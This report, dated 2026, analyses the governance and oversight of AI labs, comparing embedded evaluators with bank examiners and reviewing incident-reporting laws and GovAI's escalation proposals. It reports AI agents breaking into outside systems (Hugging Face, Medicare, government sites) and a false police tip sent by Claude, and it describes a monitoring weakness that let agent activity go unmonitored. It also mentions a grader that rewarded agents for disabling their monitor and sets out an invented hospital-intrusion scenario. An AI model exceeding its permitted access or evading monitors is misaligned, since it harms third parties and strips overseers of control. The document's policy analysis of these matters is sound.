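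Fortune (2026) reported that Altman chose the current board himself. It also interviewed a critic named Fried, who doubts that the directors are any more constrained than they were in 2023. Fried doesn't expect them to do anything extreme soon, but thinks a structure has to work for decades, under people nobody has chosen yet. He cites Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream company, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission when it was sold. The board later had a long series of disputes with the company's owners.

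### Has OpenAI's committee ever stopped a release?

The public can't tell whether the committee has ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to say in November 2025 because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Two of OpenAI's best-known delays in 2026 had other stated causes. The company limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because the Trump administration asked it to, and it described the pause in RL after the summer's break-ins as its own decision.

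A committee can also affect decisions without using its power. If Kolter told Altman that he would object to a May launch, Altman might move it to June, and outsiders would see an ordinary change of schedule. They would also see no sign of intervention if the committee had approved everything after a short discussion. OpenAI could clear this up with little downside by publishing how often the committee had required changes or delayed a release, perhaps a year later and without naming the model.

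### Do these structures change what the companies do?

AI Now, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, published *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) on the day Anthropic went public. It compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have special structures. All three promise to benefit humanity, and all three need enormous sums to train and run their models. If a special structure made much difference, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave differently from Google when the mission conflicts with profit. Lévesque concludes that all three ultimately resolve such conflicts in favour of financial interest.

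Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and its decision to keep Claude Mythos from wide release don't fit that conclusion, since both cost money, at least in the short run. But there is no public sign that the Trust influenced either decision. The founders might have done the same in an ordinary corporation, so the two cases are better evidence about the founders' values than about the company's structure.

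Anthropic's filing supports Lévesque. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that its plan depends on using AI to build better AI, that it would otherwise lose to its rivals, and that it won't slow down unilaterally. Amodei had warned in September about the dangers of this kind of acceleration. Anthropic's trust exists to protect the public from commercial pressure, but it has not kept the company from planning its business around the race. A company may reasonably decide that slowing down alone would achieve nothing, and the trustees may agree.

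Being a public benefit corporation does at least give a company's directors more freedom. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could consider the public too. But other experts in the article thought Anthropic had a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a benefit and how to measure it.

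Anthropic replies that it will report on its progress. Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress "on faith" and promised a new edition every year. The company assesses itself against goals such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, and the trustees write a closing commentary. When Bernanke joined the Trust, Anthropic called it an independent body that holds the company to its mission. That description would be more convincing if the commentary regularly stated how many Risk Reports had needed the trustees' approval, how many they had refused, and how long each of their seats on the board had been empty.

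## Resident bank examiners: the precedent Anthropic cites

Government examiners work in the offices of the largest American banks, and Amodei cited them as a model for embedded evaluators. Three federal agencies employ most of them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks and some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most other state banks. According to the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, the OCC has more than 3,000 full-time examiners and the Federal Reserve more than 2,300. It also says, based on anecdotal evidence, that each of the largest banks has hundreds of examiners.

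Federal law entitles examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs. At large banks, they spend much of their time on what the Federal Reserve calls continuous monitoring, which includes meeting regularly with managers and reading the bank's internal risk reports. They also examine particular subjects in depth, sometimes at several banks at once to compare them. If the OCC needs sworn testimony or documents from outside the bank, it can open a formal investigation and issue subpoenas. Unlike Anthropic, which could turn down individual requests from METR, a bank cannot refuse its examiners' requests.

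### From a finding to a court order

An examiner who discovers that a bank's computer model underestimates the bank's potential losses from rising interest rates can issue a formal finding called a matter requiring attention (MRA). The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a manual for its staff, allows an MRA if a practice is imprudent and could reasonably be expected to do material harm to the bank's finances or pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. It also allows one if the harm has already happened or the bank has committed a substantive violation of banking law.

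The examiner has to describe the problem, its cause, its possible consequences and what the bank must do about it. The manual forbids phrases such as "we recommend" because they make the correction sound optional. If managers can't explain during the examination how they will correct the problem, they have 30 days from receiving the finding to provide that explanation, and they must name the person responsible. The manual sets no standard deadline for the correction itself. The examiner agrees on a date with the bank, normally checks progress every quarter, and records the finding as past due if the bank misses the date.

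An MRA is weaker than a court order but stronger than a duty to respond, since the bank can't satisfy it by explaining why it disagrees. The OCC and FDIC wrote in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) that a bank must act on an MRA, but that failing to do so isn't in itself an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the legal grounds for an enforcement order. The agencies would still have to show that the underlying problem justified an order.

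The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) describes how the pressure increases:

| Step | What it requires of the bank | What can follow if the bank does not comply | Usually public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | Nothing | Nothing, unless the problem later meets the test for an MRA | No |
| MRA | Correct the problem by an agreed date | An enforcement action | No |
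| Memorandum of understanding | Carry out agreed corrections | A formal order | No |
| Cease-and-desist order | Obey specific requirements and limits on its activities | A court case, fines or, for wilful violations, receivership | Yes |

The OCC normally gives a bank a chance to correct a problem at each step before moving to the next. It aims to present any proposed enforcement action within 180 days of starting the examination that led to it. It can skip steps in an emergency, and the law lets it issue a temporary order before a full hearing if a practice is likely to make the bank insolvent.

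### Examiners don't rewrite the bank's model

The bank's staff, not the examiner who found the faulty interest-rate model, would repair it. Supervisors assess a bank's managers and controls but "do not manage or run the banks", as the Federal Reserve put it in 2023. OCC examiners must tell a bank what to correct, but may not prescribe in detail how. After the staff change the model, the examiner checks that the new version works. If the OCC rates the bank's internal auditors satisfactory, the examiner relies heavily on them for this check.

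This division of labor keeps the bank responsible for its own systems. If the examiner rewrote the model and it failed again, the bank could blame the agency, and the agency would have a reason to play down the failure.

The precedent therefore does little to support giving embedded evaluators write access. If an evaluator with an examiner's powers found a grader that rewarded agents for disabling their monitor, the evaluator could require the lab to stop rewarding that behavior. The lab's engineers would write the new grader, and the evaluator would test it. Bank supervision has something similar to a required reviewer. Some enforcement actions require a bank to submit its correction plan and wait for the OCC to say that it has no objection, which should normally take no more than 30 days. The OCC does not, however, review each change to the bank's software.

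Outsiders do take over a bank's systems when the bank fails. The FDIC usually becomes the receiver and can then run the bank for a while, sell it or close it.

### Approving the people in charge

British regulators also have a say in who runs a bank. Since 2016, under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank has needed a regulator's approval before anyone starts work in certain senior roles, including chief executive, chief risk officer and head of internal audit. The bank checks the candidate's record and sends the regulator a statement of what the person will be responsible for. The regulator considers whether the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and may hold an interview. It can approve the appointment, attach conditions or refuse. A refusal can go to a tribunal, though a bank that expects a refusal will often withdraw the application first.

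The regulator therefore has a veto over the appointment. The law has given it three months to decide, and in 2025 the government proposed cutting this to two. A firm can arrange temporary cover when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly.

In the United States, a healthy bank can normally hire whom it likes. A bank that is short of capital or in "troubled condition" must notify its regulator, generally 30 days before appointing a director or senior executive, and the regulator can object. Removing someone already in the job is harder. The regulator must prove misconduct, such as breaking the law, that harmed the bank or its depositors or enriched the person responsible. It must also prove dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety, and the accused can demand a hearing.

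A British-style rule for AI labs would first have to define the jobs it covered. At Anthropic, for example, the responsible scaling officer and the chief executive decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. At any lab, somebody has to protect the model weights and keep agents under test from escaping. The rule should apply to whoever does this work, because a lab could otherwise give an approved candidate the title of head of safety and leave the decisions to someone else. The British statement of responsibilities is meant to prevent the same evasion.

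A public agency would then need enough technical staff to judge the candidates. CAISI might be able to do this, but it has no legal power over hiring. Bank regulators can look at a candidate's record in an old profession with established standards. But there is no agreed qualification for a head of AI safety, and there are few plausible candidates, many of whom hold stock in a lab or have friends there. The agency could more easily assess the job itself, including whether the person would have authority to stop a training run and whether their pay would depend on release dates.

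Delay would also be a problem. A lab that waited three months for a head of security might finish a large training run in the meantime, so the law would need a shorter deadline or temporary approvals. The law should also require written reasons and allow an appeal. Without these safeguards, an administration in dispute with a lab, as Trump's was with Anthropic in 2026, could reject one candidate after another.

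Even the British rule lets a bank dismiss a senior manager without the regulator's permission, though the bank must report the departure. This gap would be serious at a lab, which could appoint an approved head of safety and then dismiss her when she objected to a launch. Requiring a private interview between the departing officer and the agency would at least let the agency learn about the objection.

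Congress could instead copy the narrower American rule and require notice of senior appointments only after a serious incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. This would give the government less opportunity to interfere in ordinary hiring, but it would not help prevent a lab's first serious incident.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise money. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California closed the bank on March 10.

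The Federal Reserve had supervised the bank for more than 20 years. In April 2023 it published a review of its own supervision, which found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Twelve were "matters requiring immediate attention", the more urgent category. Fifteen had been open for more than a year, the oldest since June 2019.

| Date | What supervisors knew or did |
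|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Noticed weak management of interest-rate risk in three annual examinations, but issued no formal finding at the time |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity (the bank's ability to pay customers who withdrew their money), but left its liquidity rating satisfactory |
| May 2022 | Issued urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's ratings for the first time since at least 2017, and planned a memorandum of understanding |
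| November 2022 | Issued a finding on the bank's interest-rate models |
| December 2022 | Warned senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| March 2023 | Still had the memorandum in draft when the bank failed |

Supervisors took more than two years to issue a formal finding about the interest-rate problem, and the bank failed less than four months later. They also spent more than seven months on a memorandum they never delivered.

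The Federal Reserve called its own approach "too deliberative". In late 2021, the supervisors considered giving the bank a poor rating for governance, but another team had rated it satisfactory only months earlier, and they decided they needed more evidence. They usually sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington before changing a rating. They also delayed the memorandum while they considered whether coming examinations might add to it. Some told the reviewers that policy since 2018 had put the burden of proof on supervisors and encouraged them to reduce the burden on banks. Staff had earlier dropped a memorandum on information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

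Supervisors were also short of resources. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. The San Francisco team responsible for the bank got permission to expand from about 8 people to 20 only after the bank had outgrown the lighter rules for smaller institutions.

Accounts differ on how much policy was to blame. Michael Barr, who led the review, had recently taken over supervision from Randal Quarles, so the criticism of earlier policy was partly a criticism of his predecessor. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) was more critical of the supervisory staff and did not blame a less assertive culture under Quarles, as the law firm Davis Polk points out. On either account, supervisors had the legal power to act sooner.

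Other bank failures had followed a similar pattern. The inspector general had reviewed 35 of them in 2011 and, according to the Federal Reserve, concluded that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time. Failed banks are a biased sample, though, because outsiders usually hear nothing when a bank corrects a problem after an MRA. Silicon Valley Bank itself had received 54 findings since 2019 and had apparently resolved about 23 of them.

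Likewise, a power to intervene in AI labs may be of little use if officials need overwhelming evidence before using it. METR's evidence about Anthropic's acceleration was ambiguous even to the company's own researchers. An agency that waited for agreement among experts could easily spend seven months on a memorandum while a lab trained two more models. Some events, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, would be too fast even for the ordinary 30-day deadline.

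### The Beim report and Carmen Segarra

Examiners may also hesitate because they have come to see things as the bank does. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, calls this cultural capture (GAO 2019) and distinguishes it from pressure created by an agency's funding, as when a regulator depends on fees from banks.

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study its supervision of banks. Beim's 27-page report described a culture of groupthink, according to Common Dreams (2014). Managers made decisions by consensus, and several layers of review weakened the findings. Examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors. Some people thought supervisors had been too deferential to banks. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360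 (2014) quotes Beim as saying that senior officers asked him to remove this remark and that he refused.

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change it. The Fed dismissed her after about seven months. She sued, and CU Times (2014) reports her claim that she lost her job for doing what Beim had recommended. She had secretly recorded meetings, and journalists published extracts in September 2014.

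The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra over her performance. A court threw out her case in 2014 because the whistleblower statute required a violation of a law or regulation, and the guidance she accused Goldman of breaking was neither. The court did not decide whether she was right about Goldman. At a U.S. Senate hearing that November, one senator said the reports suggested it was "back to business as usual" at the New York Fed. Dudley defended his staff and said a supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer on patrol.

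Beim's report is stronger evidence than Segarra's case, which rests on a disputed dismissal and a selection of recordings. The New York Fed commissioned the report, and in 2023 the Federal Reserve cited its warnings about deference and consensus as relevant to Silicon Valley Bank, though it described the report as a draft that had not been formally completed. Neither the report nor Segarra's case establishes that working inside a bank caused the deference. Much of what Beim described happened in the regulator's own hierarchy, where managers could weaken a finding wherever the examiner worked.

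Still, regulators have worried about the effect of sharing an office. Reviewers from several countries advised the OCC to move its resident examiners out of the largest banks, partly to keep them from getting too close to managers, according to American Banker. The OCC planned to do so, but Joseph Otting, a former banker, cancelled the plan in his second week as head of the agency, calling it impractical, American Banker reported. Otting pointed to other safeguards, such as rotation. The OCC moves each large bank's lead examiner to a different bank every five years, and staff from outside the examination team review findings before they become final. GAO wanted the OCC to do more and made nine recommendations. The OCC agreed with one and, by GAO's account, disagreed with five.

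Labs could adopt both safeguards. METR could rotate its staff between companies and have people who have never worked at Anthropic review its findings. But METR is small, and rotation would not break up friendships in a field where many people already know one another.

### How supervision changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has narrowed what examiners can demand. In March 2025, the OCC removed references to banks' reputations from its handbook for examiners, *Large Bank Supervision* (2018). In October, the OCC and FDIC proposed a rule to concentrate on material financial risks. They finalized it in August 2026, effective November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

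The test for an MRA described above comes from this rule and the OCC's policy for applying it. An examiner who finds a weakness that falls short of the test can only make a supervisory observation. The examiner may not ask for a plan, suggest the bank is expected to act, or track what it does. The observation is therefore a memo, with no more formal force than METR's reviews.

The agencies are also reconsidering older findings. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reported in March that the OCC was reviewing MRAs that had not yet led to enforcement. The FDIC will convert its older findings to the new standard or close them, according to the Consumer Finance Monitor. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”*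 (2026) explains.

Supporters complained that examiners had burdened banks with demands about paperwork. Opponents replied that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies argue that the new test could have dealt with Silicon Valley Bank's problems, because examiners could reasonably have foreseen throughout 2022 that interest rates would rise considerably.

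They are probably right about interest rates. Under the old approach, examiners made dozens of findings and still missed how serious the central risk was, which is a fair argument for setting priorities. But the Federal Reserve also blamed the failure on poor management, and many of the bank's open findings concerned information technology or internal controls. Some of these might now be classed as observations, which the bank could ignore.

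A similar test would be a poor fit for AI. A grader that rewards cheating may cause no measurable harm while a lab is using it, and the model trained with it may behave well for months. If evaluators could demand a correction only when financial loss was likely, the law would exclude many of the problems METR and Apollo look for.

### Embedded evaluators compared with examiners

| | OCC examiner at a large bank | METR at Anthropic |
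|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law | A voluntary commitment |
| Effect of a serious finding | The bank must correct the problem | Anthropic may ignore it |
| Route to enforcement | Orders, fines and the courts | Publicity |
| Funding | Compulsory fees that banks pay to the OCC | Donations, plus free tokens from Anthropic |
| Who can end the work | The agency or Congress | Anthropic or METR |
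| Publication | Findings are confidential, but formal orders are normally public | METR publishes its conclusions, and Anthropic can redact the evidence |

A resident bank examiner and an embedded AI evaluator both work inside the company, read internal records, talk to staff and report in writing, and both may become too friendly with the people they assess. The examiner's main advantage is that a government agency can act on the report. If METR's criticism of the February Risk Report had been a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA), Anthropic would have had to name someone to correct the problem and agree on a date.

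The OCC is a public body, but its money comes from fees that it sets and collects from banks. A bank can't withhold payment after an unwelcome finding, but it can sometimes change its charter and move to another regulator, so the OCC has some reason to keep banks content. A levy on AI labs would avoid this weakness only if the labs couldn't choose their supervisor. METR's donor funding makes it more independent of Anthropic than the OCC is of banks, but the donors could stop giving at any time.

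Examiners also have more secure access, because a bank can't remove one for writing a harsh report. An examiner's own agency can still dismiss or overrule her, as Segarra's case shows.

Unlike bank examiners, METR can publish its conclusions while the company is still deciding what to do. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank could not see the 31 findings. Publishing them might have made the bank fix its problems sooner, or it might have started the run earlier. A lab has no depositors who could start a run, so there is less reason to keep an evaluator's findings secret.

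Anthropic could copy part of the MRA procedure without waiting for Congress. For every serious finding by METR, it could agree to name an employee responsible for correcting it, set a deadline, and have METR check progress each quarter. METR could then publicly report overdue corrections, but no agency would enforce them.

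## Who may tell governments what happens inside a lab

Officials usually learn what happened inside a lab from the lab itself, because embedded evaluators, unlike bank examiners, don't work for the government. Outsiders could check what the lab tells officials or report to officials directly.

METR has already done some checking. For example, it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. But much of what labs tell governments is in private letters and briefings. Evaluators can't correct these without knowing what was in them, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that evaluators may read them.

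Direct reporting would let officials hear about things the company had left out. They can already read what evaluators publish, but only after the company has had a chance to redact it, and often months after the event.

### Incidents that governments heard about late

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that during evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but according to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If a detective had followed up the tip in July, they might have spent August investigating an innocent person.

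Anthropic could not report the tip until it noticed it, and a stricter duty to report would not have helped it notice. OpenAI has had trouble with both noticing and reporting. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August, then waited 10 to 40 days before telling the Australian government through a public mailbox on September 10. Days later, it published a list of incidents that omitted this one.

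OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without the company noticing. Researchers at Transluce found the intrusions. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have helped in this case.

### The White House Accord

Ten days before Anthropic's disclosure, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document, one page of which is signatures. Each company committed to four layers of controls and audits:

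1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

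Under the commitment on outsiders, as printed in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, a company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The company picks its partner, and the text sets no minimum for access, publication or the length of the work, so a six-week review of a few models might be enough.

The board committee is more useful to evaluators because it can read their reports and overrule management. Transluce already has this arrangement at OpenAI. But directors who learn that an agent has broken into a government website may worry about lawsuits, and the accord does not require them to tell the government. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties.

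Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that break it, but did not say what they would be. The signatories said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*).

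Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters that it was only "a start". The accord at least gives customers and journalists a written promise to hold the companies to, but it lets each company decide what to tell governments.

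The labs may soon write some of the reporting rules as well. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, and that its tasks would include defining how labs report incidents.

### What three state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

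The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or from losing control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

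The false tip in Philadelphia would not qualify. The break-in at Hugging Face might, since the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but OpenAI could argue that the agents had not deceived it or that the risk was not catastrophic. The company decides first whether an incident qualifies, so an agency can't challenge that decision if it never hears about the incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. If the New York and California laws had both covered the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI would have missed New York's deadline whichever day in August it found out, and would have met California's only if it found out on August 26 or later.

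Fines under either law can reach $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a large lab would probably worry more about the embarrassment of a public case than about the fine.

California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. But the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so few people outside the company and the government can tell whether one is misleading.

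An embedded evaluator such as METR could compare a summary with the assessment behind it and attach a signed note explaining any disagreement. GovAI suggests that embedded assessments could supply evidence for these reports, and the quarterly publication it recommends would match California's schedule. A lab could adopt this check without a new law.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027, is the only one of the three to require an outside audit. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law also requires each of them to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. An auditor can check whether a lab has met its legal duties, but a lab with a weak framework might still pass. A yearly audit is also too slow to be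 the main way of discovering incidents, because the auditor might not see the records of a February break-in until the following winter.

None of the three laws requires an evaluator to report an incident to the state. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and an evaluator could in principle do the same. But most of what evaluators know is confidential, and their agreements with the lab may forbid them to pass it on.

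### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

A lab's employees are the people most likely to know what it has left out of a report. Görgen cites a New York Times article in which OpenAI employees said that, months before the break-in at Hugging Face, they had warned management that the company was not adequately monitoring its new models during tests. Management replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

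Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company says they violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the researchers had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. The allegation concerns METR, and the researchers deny wrongdoing.

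OpenAI investigated the three and dismissed them, but it is still disputed whether they gave METR anything it wasn't entitled to see. In Korbak's case, permitted and unpermitted sharing may have been hard to tell apart, because his job had included helping outside evaluators investigate the Hugging Face attack. A conversation with METR could have been part of his work or a breach of confidence, depending on what OpenAI had agreed to share.

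The reports describe a disclosure to a private organisation, but whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to public authorities or to someone inside the company. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may well include safety researchers. Covered employees can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

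If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had legitimate, independent reasons. But METR is not among the listed recipients, so SB 53 would probably not protect someone who sent METR the same information. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job and suspected violations of any law, but it too mainly protects reports to public bodies or within the company.

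Federal securities law might help if a lab misled investors, because an employee can report that to the SEC. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November, its staff have also had the protections that apply at public companies. Hiding a catastrophic risk from shareholders could well break securities law, but concealing a false police tip probably would not.

Outside evaluators generally have less protection than the lab's own staff, because most of these rules were written for employees. One exception is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It protects any individual from liability under trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would cover a researcher from METR or Apollo, but it might not protect them from a claim that they had broken a confidentiality agreement,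 and it wouldn't stop the lab from ending their work there.

The dismissal of the three researchers may make evaluators' work harder, whether or not it was justified. GovAI expects that employees will tell on-site evaluators things they would not put through formal channels, including concerns they haven't raised with management. It also warns that some may censor themselves when evaluators are present. An OpenAI employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs might reasonably want written permission before telling METR anything.

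### GovAI's seven questions

Agreements between labs and evaluators could settle in advance what an evaluator may tell a government. GovAI's paper on embedded assessments identifies seven questions for such an agreement and recommends an answer to each.

| Question | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment |
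| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with access equal to that of internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously where possible |
| When do they investigate? | As concerns arise, with targeted work after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern the work? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed beforehand |
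| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions and a public response from the lab |
| Who hears about serious or unresolved problems? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

An evaluator who is already inside has a better chance of finding a problem before it becomes an incident. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, which would then probably escape monitoring. METR also found a bug that left some agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. METR and Redwood Research went into OpenAI only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They spent six days there and could not question the model involved.

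Evaluators who visit only after incidents depend on the company to report them. GovAI discusses unannounced visits, which are standard in food and drug inspection, as a partial remedy. Such visits would be awkward to organise at a lab, where evaluators need security clearance, company laptops and sometimes an escort.

GovAI recommends protecting evaluators from liability, for example through a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope. It also recommends that the agreement preserve any whistleblowing rights and exempt them from confidentiality. Governments can sometimes obtain an evaluator's records despite a confidentiality agreement, which doesn't normally excuse anyone from obeying a subpoena. GovAI cites a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. But officials can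 only demand a document if they have some idea that it exists.

### From a senior employee to a government

GovAI considers four ways to handle a serious finding: having no formal procedure, or escalating it to a senior employee responsible for safety, to an independent body such as the board, or to a government agency. METR's March work at Anthropic apparently had no formal procedure. That was fine for a bug Anthropic wanted to fix, but if the company had refused to fix it, METR would have had no set way to escalate the finding.

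GovAI favours having the evaluator report first to a senior employee, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who would be formally accountable for the company's response. If the response was inadequate or the problem particularly serious, the evaluator could go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, such as a possible crime or an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government agency. The agreement would name the agency, define the threshold for reporting to it and specify what the evaluator must still leave out.

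However, the arrangement GovAI wants labs to adopt now would let evaluators report only as far as the board. GovAI lists escalation to government as a high-priority extension, because companies that admit evaluators voluntarily may refuse those who can report them to government. That worry is reasonable, but it applies mostly to the companies that most need watching. Anthropic and OpenAI have already publicly promised to admit evaluators, and either would have some trouble explaining why its evaluators could report a break-in to the board but not to the police.

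American auditing law has required a similar sequence since 1995. If the auditor of a public company finds a likely illegal act, it must normally make sure that management and the board's audit committee know. The auditor must report to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, management fails to correct it, and that failure would force the auditor to qualify its opinion or resign. The company then has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must give its report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns.

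The rule gives the company the first chance to report, and an auditor who doesn't receive a copy of the company's report knows that the company hasn't filed one. The rule also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over the contents of its own report. A law on embedded evaluation could copy these provisions. But auditors can check accounts against established rules, whereas GovAI leaves open which AI incidents should be serious enough to trigger escalation.

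### An invented case: the hospital break-in

Suppose an evaluator is reading old monitoring alerts at a lab on Monday, March 1, 2027. One alert suggests that three weeks earlier, during a coding task, an agent used a stolen password to copy patient records from a hospital. An engineer closed the alert as a false alarm, and nobody told the hospital or any government.

The evaluator should take this to the company first, because she may have misread it. The "hospital" might be a fake the lab built to test whether agents steal data. But the logs show that the hospital is real, and she sends a written account that afternoon to the senior employee responsible for safety.

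Her account makes it very hard for the company to claim later that it had not discovered the incident. If the break-in counts as a critical safety incident, New York's deadline is Thursday, March 4, and California's is Tuesday, March 16. The senior employee might reply that nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive the lab, so the company has nothing to report under either law. That may be correct, but the patients would still want to know, and the agent may have used the same password elsewhere.

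On Thursday, the evaluator goes to the board committee. Many disputes would probably end at this step, since directors who have received a written warning will not want to explain later why they ignored it. The committee could order management to call the hospital and the authorities that day.

If the committee has done nothing by Monday, March 8, an agreement that includes GovAI's final step would let the evaluator report to the named agency. She would describe what the agent did, which systems it entered and what it copied. She could leave out how the lab trained the model, because the agency doesn't need that information to protect the hospital. The agreement should specify that an actual intrusion into another organisation's computers meets the threshold. Otherwise, the lab and the evaluator might spend another week arguing about whether it was serious enough.

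Without that step, her choices are worse. She could publish, but the lab might redact the incident, and readers would see only a warning that something important was missing. She could use California's public channel, but the incident may not qualify, and the lab might accuse her of breaking her contract. If she suspected that the lab had broken a law, she could tell an official in confidence and rely on the trade-secrets act. Her organisation could lose its access if she did any of these, so she might be tempted to wait for the next quarterly report.

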